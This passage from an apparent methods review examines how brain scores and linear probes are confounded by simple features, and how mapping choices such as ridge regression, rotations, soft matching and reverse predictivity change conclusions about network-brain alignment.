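The link with grammar is only a correlation between two curves that rise early and then flatten. Anything else a model learns in its first few billion tokens would produce the same pattern, including the meanings of common words, which accounted for most of the brain score in Pereira. Testing this properly would require adding static word embeddings to the regression at every stage of training to see whether the rise in brain scores remains.

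Studies from 2026 added more controls, with conflicting results. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) tested whether the correlations depend on the large number of activations by reducing the number of dimensions, and found that the correlations remained. Parra also compared 19 transformers trained on text with transformers that had the same architecture and training objective but were trained on protein sequences. Only the text models matched the Pereira data. Since a protein model can also encode length and position, the difference suggests that the match depends on something the text models learned from language, though word meanings alone might explain it.

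Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set criteria for alignment that required more than good predictions. None of the language models tested met them, and control analyses explained the apparent successes.

Merlin and Toneva (2026) took a more direct approach in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, training language models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at modelling text. On a collection of more than 200 language tasks, these models did worse than matched models that still predicted brain activity well. So the information that supports brain predictions seems to matter for language ability. It could still be fairly simple, because a model that lost information about word meanings would do worse at both brain prediction and the language tasks.

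Controls for sound and timing are also well established in studies that use recorded speech. Nastase points out that many brain-scan studies since 2016 have fitted the rates of words and speech sounds alongside the language features of interest. Position within a story has received less attention.

### Brain signals that precede a word

Some confounds come from language itself and remain even when the experiment and the train-test split are sound. They affect the apparent discovery that brain activity contains information about a word before the person hears it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes in people's brains as they listened to a story. Static embeddings of each word predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, which seemed to show that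 the brain had already predicted the word.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, proposed another explanation, which is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. Someone who hears "Statue of" is probably about to hear "Liberty", so the embedding of "Liberty" carries information about the words before it.

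A small calculation shows what follows. Let $x_t$ be some feature of the current word and $x_{t+1}$ the same feature of the next word, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Imagine a brain that responds only to the current word, so that its response is $y_t = x_t$. An encoding model that predicts this response from the next word will achieve

$$\mathrm{corr}(y_t, x_{t+1}) = \mathrm{corr}(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \rho.$$

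If $\rho$ is 0.3, the next word predicts the response with a correlation of 0.3, although this brain makes no predictions. Contiguous splits do not remove this correlation, because the same dependencies hold in every stretch of English.

The early signal was also stronger before predictable words, which had seemed to support prediction. But a word is predictable precisely when the preceding words carry a lot of information about it, so $\rho$ is also higher before such words.

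Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the brain with two systems that cannot predict anything. One represented each word by an arbitrary fixed vector, and the other represented only the sound of the speech. Antonello (2026, *Language Models*) explains in a commentary that both showed the same signs of prediction that earlier studies had found in the brain.

Schönmann and colleagues found that the problem remains even after removing from each word's embedding whatever the preceding words can predict and fitting the brain data with what is left. One likely reason is that a linear correction removes only the dependencies it can represent, and language contains many others.

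A signal that a sound recording also produces cannot count as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. The brain may well predict them, and there is other evidence that people do.

### Applying the same test to probes

Probes can have all of these problems, and the remedy is again to compare the fit with what the simplest features that correlate with the target can achieve. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell lies from true statements, and the lies in the dataset are longer and contain more negations. The researcher should fit three classifiers on the same training items, one on length and negation, one on the activations, and one on both. If their accuracies are 80%, 88% and 89%, and guessing gives 50%, the activations add 9 points to what the simple features achieve, far less than the 38 points above chance that the probe scores on its own.

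Probes also need the equivalent of a contiguous split. When many statements share a template or many sentences come from one document, researchers should hold out whole templates, documents or topics.

When an untrained network scores well, some feature that is easy to compute from the input probably predicts the target. Sentence length, position and word identity are good features to try first.

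Subtracting simple features can also remove too much. If lying makes statements longer, some of the variance that length explains belongs to the concept, and variance partitioning cannot show how much. New test items can better separate the concept from features like length, as the empty meadows and cats on sofas did for the animal probe. For lying, these items would be short lies without negations and long, true statements with many negations.

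## Choosing how flexible the mapping may be

Most of the brain scores described so far come from ridge regression, which can combine a layer's activations in almost any proportions. Researchers can also use a stricter mapping, such as one that pairs each unit with a single neuron, or a more flexible one, such as a nonlinear network. This choice can determine whether a network counts as similar to a brain, and which of several networks counts as the most similar.

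### From paired units to nonlinear maps

If some mapping in a class can undo a difference between two systems, a comparison using that class won't detect the difference. The table lists the common classes, roughly from narrowest to most flexible.

| Mapping class | What a mapping may do | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pair each unit with one unit in the other system | The order of the units |
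| Soft matching | Split a unit's match among several units | Also the number of units, such as duplicates |
| Rotation | Turn or reflect the whole space of activations | How features are spread over units, if distances between inputs stay the same |
| Sparse regression | Predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units | The scale of units, and mixing among a few of them |
| Ridge regression | Predict each unit from a weighted sum of all units | Any mixing and, as far as the penalty allows, any stretching |
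| Nonlinear maps | Also apply thresholds, products and other functions | Whether a system has already computed a feature or only contains the information to compute it |

The order is only rough because a rotation can mix all the units but not rescale them, while sparse regression can rescale units but not mix them all.

Suppose system A has two units. Unit $a_1$ is $+1$ for pictures with an animal and $-1$ for the rest, and $a_2$ is $+1$ outdoors and $-1$ indoors. System B contains the same information, rotated by 45 degrees:

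$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Picture | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, outdoors | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Animal, indoors | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| No animal, outdoors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| No animal, indoors | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

B passes a linear test perfectly, since $a_1 = (b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $a_2 = (b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$. But neither unit in B tracks animals. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, $b_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so even the best pairing of units explains only half the variance. Unit matching fails more clearly in larger systems. After a random rotation of 100 uncorrelated units, a unit in one system typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with a unit in the other.

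Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can change the distances between the activations for different inputs. For example, if system C has $c_1 = a_1$ and $c_2 = a_2/10$, animals indoors and animals outdoors produce almost the same activations in C. No rotation turns C into A, but a linear regression can do so by multiplying $c_2$ by 10. A good linear fit therefore does not show that a distinction is prominent. Ridge regression is partly sensitive to this stretching because it penalizes large weights.

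Nonlinear maps hide even more differences between networks. A nonlinear map could compute the earlier product $x_1x_2$ directly from the two inputs, so it would score equally well whether or not the network had computed the product.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced soft matching because one-to-one matching requires both systems to have the same number of units. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of one system and unit $j$ of the other, the score is

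$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}.$$

The weights $P_{ij}$ cannot be negative. They sum to $1/N_x$ for each of the $N_x$ units in the first system and to $1/N_y$ for each of the $N_y$ units in the second. Every unit must therefore be matched, which prevents a large system from matching everything well. For example, a six-unit system might contain copies of all the units in two unrelated three-unit systems. If each unit in the small systems were matched to the most similar unit in the large one, both small systems would match it perfectly. With soft matching, each scores 0.5, because half of the large system's units have no good match in the small system.

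Ignoring rotations would lose no information if networks spread features over their units arbitrarily. To test this, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activations of one network in each pair of image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The soft matching score fell steadily, so the units of the two networks had corresponded better than chance before the rotation. The same happened when the networks had different architectures or different training images. This is probably because the nonlinear step in each layer acts on every unit separately, which makes the units a special set of axes.

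### Matching the mapping to the research goal

Ivanova and colleagues argue that linear regression should not be the default, though it usually is. They examine three common reasons for preferring it and find that each applies only to some research goals.

Restricting the mapping to be linear can make comparisons between sets of features fairer, because a powerful nonlinear map could turn an early layer's features into a late layer's and erase the difference under study. The restriction is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether a brain area carries any information about a feature, or who wants the most accurate possible simulation of a brain area to try out experiments on it.

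Linear weights are also supposed to be easy to interpret. They are easier to interpret when people can name the features, such as "faces", and harder when features are correlated or a penalty shrinks the weights. The activations of a deep layer usually have no names, so weights on them are harder to interpret too. If the goal is to describe each neuron by a few features, the map should be sparse as well as linear.

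The biological argument for a linear mapping is that a later brain area could read out a feature by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. This applies only to maps from brain activity to features, not to encoding models, which map features to brain activity. Ivanova and colleagues add that real readout is probably sparse and nonlinear, and that a regression can use signals that no neuron could. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of lines from V1 scans partly from broad biases across voxels, which are distinct from the activity of the small columns of neurons that respond to particular orientations.

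The readout argument is stronger for probes on artificial networks, because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations. But a probe can be fitted with any weights, including ones that layer doesn't use.

Ivanova and colleagues propose measuring how complex a mapping is instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear. Possible measures include the number of parameters, the description length and the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. Each has drawbacks. By parameter count, for instance, a map that uses 5 of 500 features is no simpler than one that uses them all. If two sets of features predict a brain area equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping may be the better match.

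### Letting brains set the standard

Their argument leaves open how flexible a mapping should be when judging whether a network resembles a brain. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using data from multiple animals to decide. No two animals have identical brains, so even mapping one animal's V1 onto another's requires some flexibility. They propose allowing the same amount, and no more, when comparing a network with a brain. They therefore define the inter-animal transform class as the narrowest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible.

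A good candidate has to predict an area in one animal from the same area in another, and it also has to tell different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measure this combination with the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between an animal's area and the same area in other animals, and $b$ is its average dissimilarity to different areas. Mappings can fail by being too strict as well as too flexible. If a moderate mapping gives $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, the score is 0.5. A very strict mapping might make everything look different, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.8$, which lowers the score to about 0.13. A very flexible one might make everything look alike, with $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, for a score of 0.2.

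The first test used a simulated population of AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit took a weighted sum $x$ and passed it through the softplus function, $y = \ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of setting negative values to zero. Ridge regression mapped the weighted sums of one network onto those of another very well at every layer. When it mapped the softplus outputs instead, it did only moderately well in the middle layers, because the nonlinearity obscured the nearly linear relationship between the networks.

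Thobani and colleagues therefore designed a mapping they call the Zippering Transform. It undoes softplus with $x = \ln(e^y - 1)$, applies a linear map, and applies softplus again. The transform predicted the other network clearly better than ridge regression did, and almost as well as a seven-layer nonlinear network trained on a million images. It also had a higher silhouette score than either, because the nonlinear network made different layers look more alike. Soft matching did worse than ridge regression at predicting the same layer and at distinguishing between layers.

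Applying the same approach to real brains requires an approximation, since nobody knows the exact nonlinearity of each neuron. Thobani and colleagues used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli, 50 times each. Soft matching was again the least accurate at predicting one mouse's responses from those of other mice. Ridge regression did much better, and approximate Zippering did better still. Both also separated the brain areas better than soft matching.

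In people, the nonlinearity made no visible difference. On NSD brain scans covering 1,000 images and seven visual areas, ridge regression was best at predicting one person's brain responses from another's and had the highest silhouette score. Zippering came close but was not noticeably better, perhaps because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. Sparse regression was worse than ridge on both measures.

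This is a good but limited argument for using ridge regression on brain scans. A thousand images were too few to test a flexible nonlinear map, and Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar methods instead of searching for the narrowest class of mappings. They suspect the true class is narrower than unrestricted linear mixing, because units seem to correspond across networks to some extent.

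The poor result for soft matching conflicts with *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which found that stricter mappings told networks apart better. They compared 35 vision models from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. For each measure, they calculated how far similarity scores within a family exceeded those between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The result was 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for rotation and 2.02 for linear regression. RSA, which fits no map, reached 3.95.

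The two studies use different standards to judge measures. Networks in one family may share details of how they arrange features across units, which a strict measure can detect. Brains of the same species may differ in such details, and a strict measure would then exaggerate the difference between two healthy animals. Wu and colleagues also assume that networks from one family should look alike, though they acknowledge that different families may converge on similar representations. Variation between individuals seems the more relevant standard for comparisons with brains.

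### Different mappings, different verdicts

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, compared two mapping classes on the same NSD scans. For each of the eight participants, they trained an encoder to compress brain responses into shorter vectors that were as similar as possible each time the person saw the same image. They then predicted these vectors from the final layers of four networks and tested how well each prediction identified the correct image among 515 new ones. A mean rank of 1 for the correct image is perfect, and guessing gives 258.

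One mapping class was ridge regression. The other allowed only near-rotations, which are rotations adapted to vectors of different lengths.

| Network | Mean rank, near-rotation | Mean rank, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| ViT AugReg (image classifier) | 13.33 | 8.85 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 21.65 | 7.86 |
| DINOv2 (images without labels) | 22.71 | 5.86 |
| all-MiniLM (language model) | 35.62 | 27.05 |

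The best network under near-rotations and the best under ridge regression each came third under the other mapping. A claim that brains resemble networks trained without labels more than they resemble image classifiers would therefore depend on the mapping.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues mapped between people using rotations alone and achieved a mean rank of 2.11. They found these rotations by comparing the overall geometry of people's vectors, without using any images that both people had seen. When they fit the mapping on shared images instead, the mean rank was 1.64 with ridge regression and 1.68 with rotation, so ridge regression's extra flexibility hardly helped. By the standard of Thobani and colleagues, rotation would then be the right class of mapping for these vectors, and 13.33 would be a fairer score for the networks than 5.86.

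However, the comparison favours brains. All eight people's vectors came from encoders with the same design and training objective, which may have made the vectors' geometry more alike. The networks' activations did not go through such an encoder. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the encoder's contribution from that of the brains. The gap between 13.33 and 2.11 reflects a real difference in how easily these vectors line up, but differences between networks and brains may explain only part of it.

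A flexible mapping can also hide the effect of training. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, predicted the firing of single neurons in macaques, limiting each prediction to between 5 and 1,000 network units. They selected the units with a penalty that forces most weights to zero, then refitted the weights of those units with ridge regression. In V1, an AlexNet trained to classify objects was clearly better than one with random weights when the regression could use few units, but the random network came close when the regression could combine hundreds.

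This fits the random-features theorem, since a regression needs many random units to build a target that none of them computes. In the trained network, a few units already respond somewhat like the neuron. Sparse regression is therefore useful for separating what a network learned from what a large regression can construct, at least for single neurons. It is less suitable for brain scans, because each voxel averages over many neurons and predicting it may require many units. This may be why sparse regression did poorly on the human data of Thobani and colleagues.

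Soft matching also changed the result when Khosla and Williams used NSD to compare four image classifiers, two convolutional networks and two with transformer layers, with three pathways of the visual system. Linear regression rated the networks and pathways much the same. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, better than the transformers did. All four networks also matched this pathway better than the other two pathways, as one would expect from their training. Thobani and colleagues later used ridge regression to predict the networks from the brain as well as the brain from the networks, and this separated the same networks even more strongly. The direction of a mapping, as well as its flexibility, may therefore explain why it fails to tell networks apart.

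### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the brain's true architecture, so a comparison with brain data cannot show whether the best-fitting network has the right one. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew, then compared candidate networks with it. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier steps. The candidates included a network with the same architecture as the one replacing the brain, in most cases trained from different starting weights. There was no measurement noise, and they recorded 3,000 units per layer, far more than is usual in animal experiments.

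For most layers, ridge regression gave the highest score to the correct architecture. But for several layers in three of the networks, it gave the highest score to a wrong one. In one case, it matched ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, with CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area would have wrongly concluded that the area was recurrent. Centered kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that fits no map, gave the highest score to the correct architecture every time, though sometimes by a small margin.

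The next test was harder and more realistic because the exact architecture was not among the candidates. Han and colleagues checked only whether 12 convolutional networks would score higher than 14 transformers when the target was convolutional, and lower when it was a transformer. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost all layers, both with regression and with centered kernel alignment. Photographs and rendered objects distinguished the architectures better than the images of textures and noise that researchers often use to study V1 and V2.

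They also found that AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Regression scores may therefore reveal little more about architecture than they already have.

Avitan and Golan (2025) added realistic noise in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. They fitted a linear map from each of 20 vision models to these judgments, then adjusted the randomness of the models' choices to match how much people's choices varied. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial judgments and refitted all 20 from scratch to see which best predicted those judgments.

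Even with millions of simulated judgments, the model that generated them scored best less than 80% of the time. Guessing would have given 5%, so the scores were informative, but the errors were systematic. Some models scored best too often, whichever model had produced the data. Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the linear map, which changed the distances between images and made the models more alike. More flexible maps predicted human judgments better but made the right model harder to identify. Real studies have the further problem that the right model may not be among the candidates.

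### Patterns across brain regions

Researchers can also set a stricter standard for the network instead of restricting the mapping. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 vision models on brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. With linear regression, the best models predicted activity in a person's brain regions at least as well as another person's scans did. That standard is fairly low, because one person's scans contain noise, unlike a network's activations. The average of the other nine people's scans sets a much higher standard.

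Höfling and colleagues then compared each brain region's alignment pattern with those of network layers. A region's alignment pattern lists how well that region in one person matches every visual region in another. Suppose one person's V1 matches another's V1, V2, V4 and a motion area with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. One network layer scores 0.8, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.15 on the same regions, and another scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.8. Both layers match V1 equally well, but the correlation with the brain's pattern is almost 1 for the first layer and about −0.2 for the second.

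The real patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no model matched them that closely. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Requiring a good pattern match as well as a good score left far fewer plausible models for most regions.

The main analysis used RSA because the linear scores had already reached the level of agreement between individual brains, so most of these results do not directly concern linear mappings. But with linear regression, V-JEPA 2 layers that predicted V1 well predicted higher visual areas about as well. Such a layer may contain V1's features along with many that V1 lacks, and a regression from the network to V1 can give the extra features a weight of zero.

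## Predicting in reverse and measuring how much of the network is involved

Forward predictivity is how well a network's activations predict a target, and reverse predictivity is how well the target predicts the activations. Activations unrelated to the target lower the reverse score because that regression has to predict every activation, whereas the forward regression can give them no weight.

### A perfect probe and a small share of the variance

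Suppose a layer has ten units whose activations are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The first unit's activation equals the target, say the size of the object in a picture, and the other nine depend on unrelated things such as colour and texture. A probe recovers the size perfectly by giving the first unit a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. In reverse, the size predicts the first unit perfectly and the other nine not at all. The size therefore accounts for 1 of the layer's total variance of 10, so the reverse $R^2$ is 0.1.

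Kutluozen and colleagues write the reverse score as

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of activations for input $x$, $z(x)$ is the target or list of targets, and $W$ and $\mu$ are the weights and constants that make the error smallest. The result is the share of the layer's total variance that is a linear function of the target.

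If we multiply the first unit's activations by 3, its variance rises to 9 and the total to 18, so the reverse $R^2$ becomes 0.5. The forward $R^2$ is still 1, because dividing the probe's weight by 3 cancels the change. Reverse predictivity therefore measures how prominent a target is, which forward predictivity hardly reflects. Some researchers instead score every unit separately and average the results. That average ignores the units' scales, so it would be 0.1 both before and after the multiplication.

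A low reverse score is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. A single target gives one number per input, so it can account for variance along only one direction in the space of activations. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances along the layer's principal directions, from largest to smallest. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that $r$ targets, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, can score at most

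$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

In the original example, $C_1$ is 0.1, so the size of the object has the highest reverse score possible for a single target. If one direction held 60% of the layer's variance, a score of 0.1 would be only a sixth of the maximum.

### Predicting network units from monkey neurons

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used recordings from macaque IT to predict the activity of units in image networks. For a conference abstract on the same approach, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they recorded from 288 sites in two macaques performing 45 tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars, chairs and faces, against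 natural backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in outlines, drawings and other stylised forms.

The networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the variance in IT, but many of their units could not be predicted from IT. By contrast, each monkey's IT predicted the other's about equally well. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the networks contain dimensions inaccessible to the brain. The size of the gap varies between networks. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026), a later study with different macaque recordings, reports a reverse predictivity of only 12% for a network trained without labels.

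The symmetry between monkeys is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two sets of recordings with similar numbers of sites and similar noise would predict each other about equally well even if both predictions were poor. A stronger test is whether one monkey's IT predicts another monkey's IT better than it predicts the network's units. Kar's statement in York University's account suggests that it does. Even so, a unit that recordings from 288 sites cannot predict may resemble neurons between the electrodes or in another visual area, or it may be a nonlinear function of IT activity. Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions, using only as much flexibility as mapping between animals requires.

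Muzellec and Kar then tested whether the units that IT predicts well matter for behaviour. They compared the 10% of units that IT predicted best with the 10% it predicted worst, using object-recognition data from the macaques and 80 people. The best-predicted units were better at predicting which objects both species would recognise correctly. Likewise, the IT sites that another monkey's IT predicted best were better at predicting human performance.

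This result suggests that reverse predictivity picks out a meaningful part of a network, but it could occur even if the network and the brain recognise objects differently. IT carries a lot of information about objects, so the units it predicts well probably do too, and any units with such information should help to predict mistakes about objects. In York University's account, Muzellec makes the stronger claim that the networks "rely on" components that the brain does not appear to use, but a regression cannot show what a network relies on.

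### Random networks that a probe cannot tell from trained ones

Reverse predictivity can also be used to evaluate probes, with labelled properties in place of brain responses. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of some properties if those properties linearly account for most of the variance in its activations. The forward $R^2$ can be 1 for such a network, but it can also be 1 for a network at the other extreme, which has a vast number of varied features from which a probe can assemble the properties even though most of the variance is unrelated to those properties.

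They demonstrated this in the simulation where about 100 random units were enough to decode two underlying variables almost perfectly. The simulation turned the variables, which ranged from −1 to 1, into 256 fixed, randomly chosen cosine waves, and a small network received only the waves. Some copies of the network kept random weights, while others learned to report the two variables. Some of the trained copies also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 units per layer, the scores were as follows.

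| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the random network, the variables accounted for about a fifth of the variance. Its activations formed a saddle-shaped surface when plotted along the two directions the probe used and the direction with the most remaining variance. The probe misses the saddle's curvature because it doesn't use the third direction. The same plot for the network trained with weight decay showed a flat plane.

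Weight decay probably has this effect because faint signals require large weights. To read a variable from an activation that is only a tenth as large, a network needs a weight of 10 instead of 1, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. Representing the variable strongly keeps this penalty low. So two networks that learned the same task can differ in how prominent the task's variables are, even if a probe predicts those variables equally well from both.

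In theory, the random network's reverse score should approach zero as unrelated variation increases, but it levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the limited width of the networks, which leaves the rest of the variation partly related to the variables. The input may explain it more simply. A linear function of the two variables already explained about 25% of the variance in the 256 waves, so the random network only had to preserve most of that share to reach 0.2.

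The probe also generalised less well on random networks. A probe fitted to points near the centre of the range and tested on points further out scored about 0.89 on the widest random network and 1.00 on the trained ones. The gap was larger for narrower networks. Extrapolation is therefore a useful test, but a wide enough random network can come close to passing it.

### Positions in drawn scenes

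To test real networks on images whose underlying properties they knew exactly, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a collection of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Half are in an underwater style with a dolphin and a turtle, and half are in a Western style with two horses. The probes had to recover the horizontal position and depth of each figure, 12 numbers in total. Their main network was DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels, and they used a layer with 768 activations.

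| | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$, fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward $R^2$, ridge penalty tuned for each network | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The positions were easy to decode from the trained network but accounted for less than a fifth of its variance. For the underwater scenes, the ceiling on the reverse score was 0.61. The trained network reached 35% of that ceiling, and the untrained one reached 5%. DINOv3 therefore lies between the extremes in the simulation.

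The untrained baseline's forward score depended heavily on the ridge penalty. The untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's, so the same penalty shrank its probe's weights far more. With the fixed penalty, the trained network's forward score was 2.7 times the untrained network's. Tuning the penalty for each network reduced this ratio to 1.4. Reverse scores hardly changed, because a reverse regression predicts from the positions, which have the same scale for both networks. Anyone who compares a probe with an untrained baseline should therefore tune the penalty separately for each.

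Another control weakens the case that DINOv3 learned to represent these positions. A probe on the raw pixels of each image, reduced to 32 by 32, reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.995. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.17, about the same as for the trained network and 42% of the ceiling for pixels. The figures move around in otherwise similar scenes, so their positions determine much of what changes from image to image. By these measures, training made DINOv3 preserve positions better than random layers do, but the positions were at least as accessible in the pixels.

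Transfer between the two drawing styles is better evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, this time with activations averaged over small patches of the image. Within a style, predictions had an average correlation with the true positions of 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, these correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23, so the gap was about 0.4 in both cases. For animals, the trained network's correlation across styles was about 0.76, while the untrained network's fell to around zero.

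Correlations overstate how well the probe transferred because they ignore errors of scale. Without any correction, the transferred probe had an $R^2$ of −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. After the predictions were rescaled using half of the new style's images, $R^2$ on the network's main summary vector was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The untrained network scored 0.02 at most. Some of what DINOv3 encodes about position is independent of drawing style, but a probe trained on one style would measure positions poorly in the other.

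Training had mixed effects on other networks in this test. CLIP, an image-and-caption network, transferred only slightly better after training (a correlation of 0.34, up from 0.31), and ResNet-50 transferred worse (0.27, down from 0.46). But all six transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tested had higher reverse predictivity after training, by 0.145 to 0.235.

### Benchmarks where the comparison reverses

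That advantage disappeared on some simpler images. Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the test with the trained and untrained DINOv3 on three standard collections of pictures that mostly show a single object against a plain background.

| Collection | Forward $R^2$, trained | Forward $R^2$, untrained | Reverse $R^2$, trained | Reverse $R^2$, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
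| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The untrained network had the higher reverse score on all three datasets. In these simple pictures, a few properties such as the object's position, scale and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84. A random network whose activations stay close to its input can therefore score highly without learning anything. After dividing by the ceiling, the trained network scores higher on MPI3D, at 53% against 42%, but the division makes little difference for the other two datasets.

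The result can also depend on how researchers encode the properties. An angle, for example, can be encoded as a single number or as its sine and cosine. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse score was 0.56 lower after training with one encoding of the properties and 0.08 higher with another. The change in score switched sign in this way for two of six combinations of network and collection. A reverse score therefore applies only to a specific list of targets encoded in a specific way, and does not measure a network's general quality.

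The results were more consistent for photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, such as hair colour. The trained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling, and the untrained ones reached 7–11%.

### How much variance a concept should have

Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a low reverse score rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but it does not rule out other kinds of structure. If a network represents a property faithfully along a curve, such as the hours of the day around a circle, a linear measure may miss much of that structure. Reverse predictivity also gives little weight to properties that matter only occasionally, because a direction that is active in one image out of a thousand contributes almost nothing to the total variance, however clearly it marks that image. Networks may also store more features than they have units by giving them overlapping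 directions, and a linear probe can also have difficulty reading a property stored this way.

A more basic reason not to expect high scores from ordinary networks is that a general-purpose network has to support many tasks, so it is likely to represent much more than any one researcher's list of properties. If a network gave equal variance to 200 unrelated properties, every one of them could be perfectly decodable, yet each would account for only 0.5% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues also make this argument, and add that responses in the visual cortex are spread over a great many dimensions too. In their simulation, a network came close to a linear world model only when its sole task was to report the two variables and training penalized it for representing them faintly. Nothing comparable in DINOv3's training favours representing 12 positions.

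We would therefore expect a capable network to have a low reverse score for a single concept, so a low score is little reason to doubt that the network has the concept. The score is more informative when researchers compare it with a ceiling and with the score of an untrained network.

The argument is less effective against Muzellec and Kar's finding. Their predictors were recordings from a large part of the visual system, which also has to support many tasks. If a network and IT represented the same wide range of things, the recordings should predict most of the network's units. Many units were unpredictable, which suggests that the two differ in what they represent, or at least in how they arrange it, even if the difference is useful for the network's tasks.

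### The spectrum and the alignment

Forward and reverse scores depend on the same two properties of a network in different ways. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separate them using methods from statistical physics. Let $X$ be the table of a layer's activations, with one row per image, and $Y$ the matching table of neural responses. They split the activations into components:

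$$XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern over the images, with one number for every image. For example, it may be high for faces and low for everything else. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the activations vary according to that pattern, and the full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. $W_i$ is the share of the neural responses' variance that follows pattern $i$. The $W_i$ thus describe the alignment between the network and the brain. After ridge regression on $p$ images, the expected prediction error, as a share of the responses' total size, is

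$$E_g(p) = \sum_i W_i E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + p\lambda_i}\right)^2.$$

The numbers $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend only on the spectrum, the ridge penalty and the number of images.

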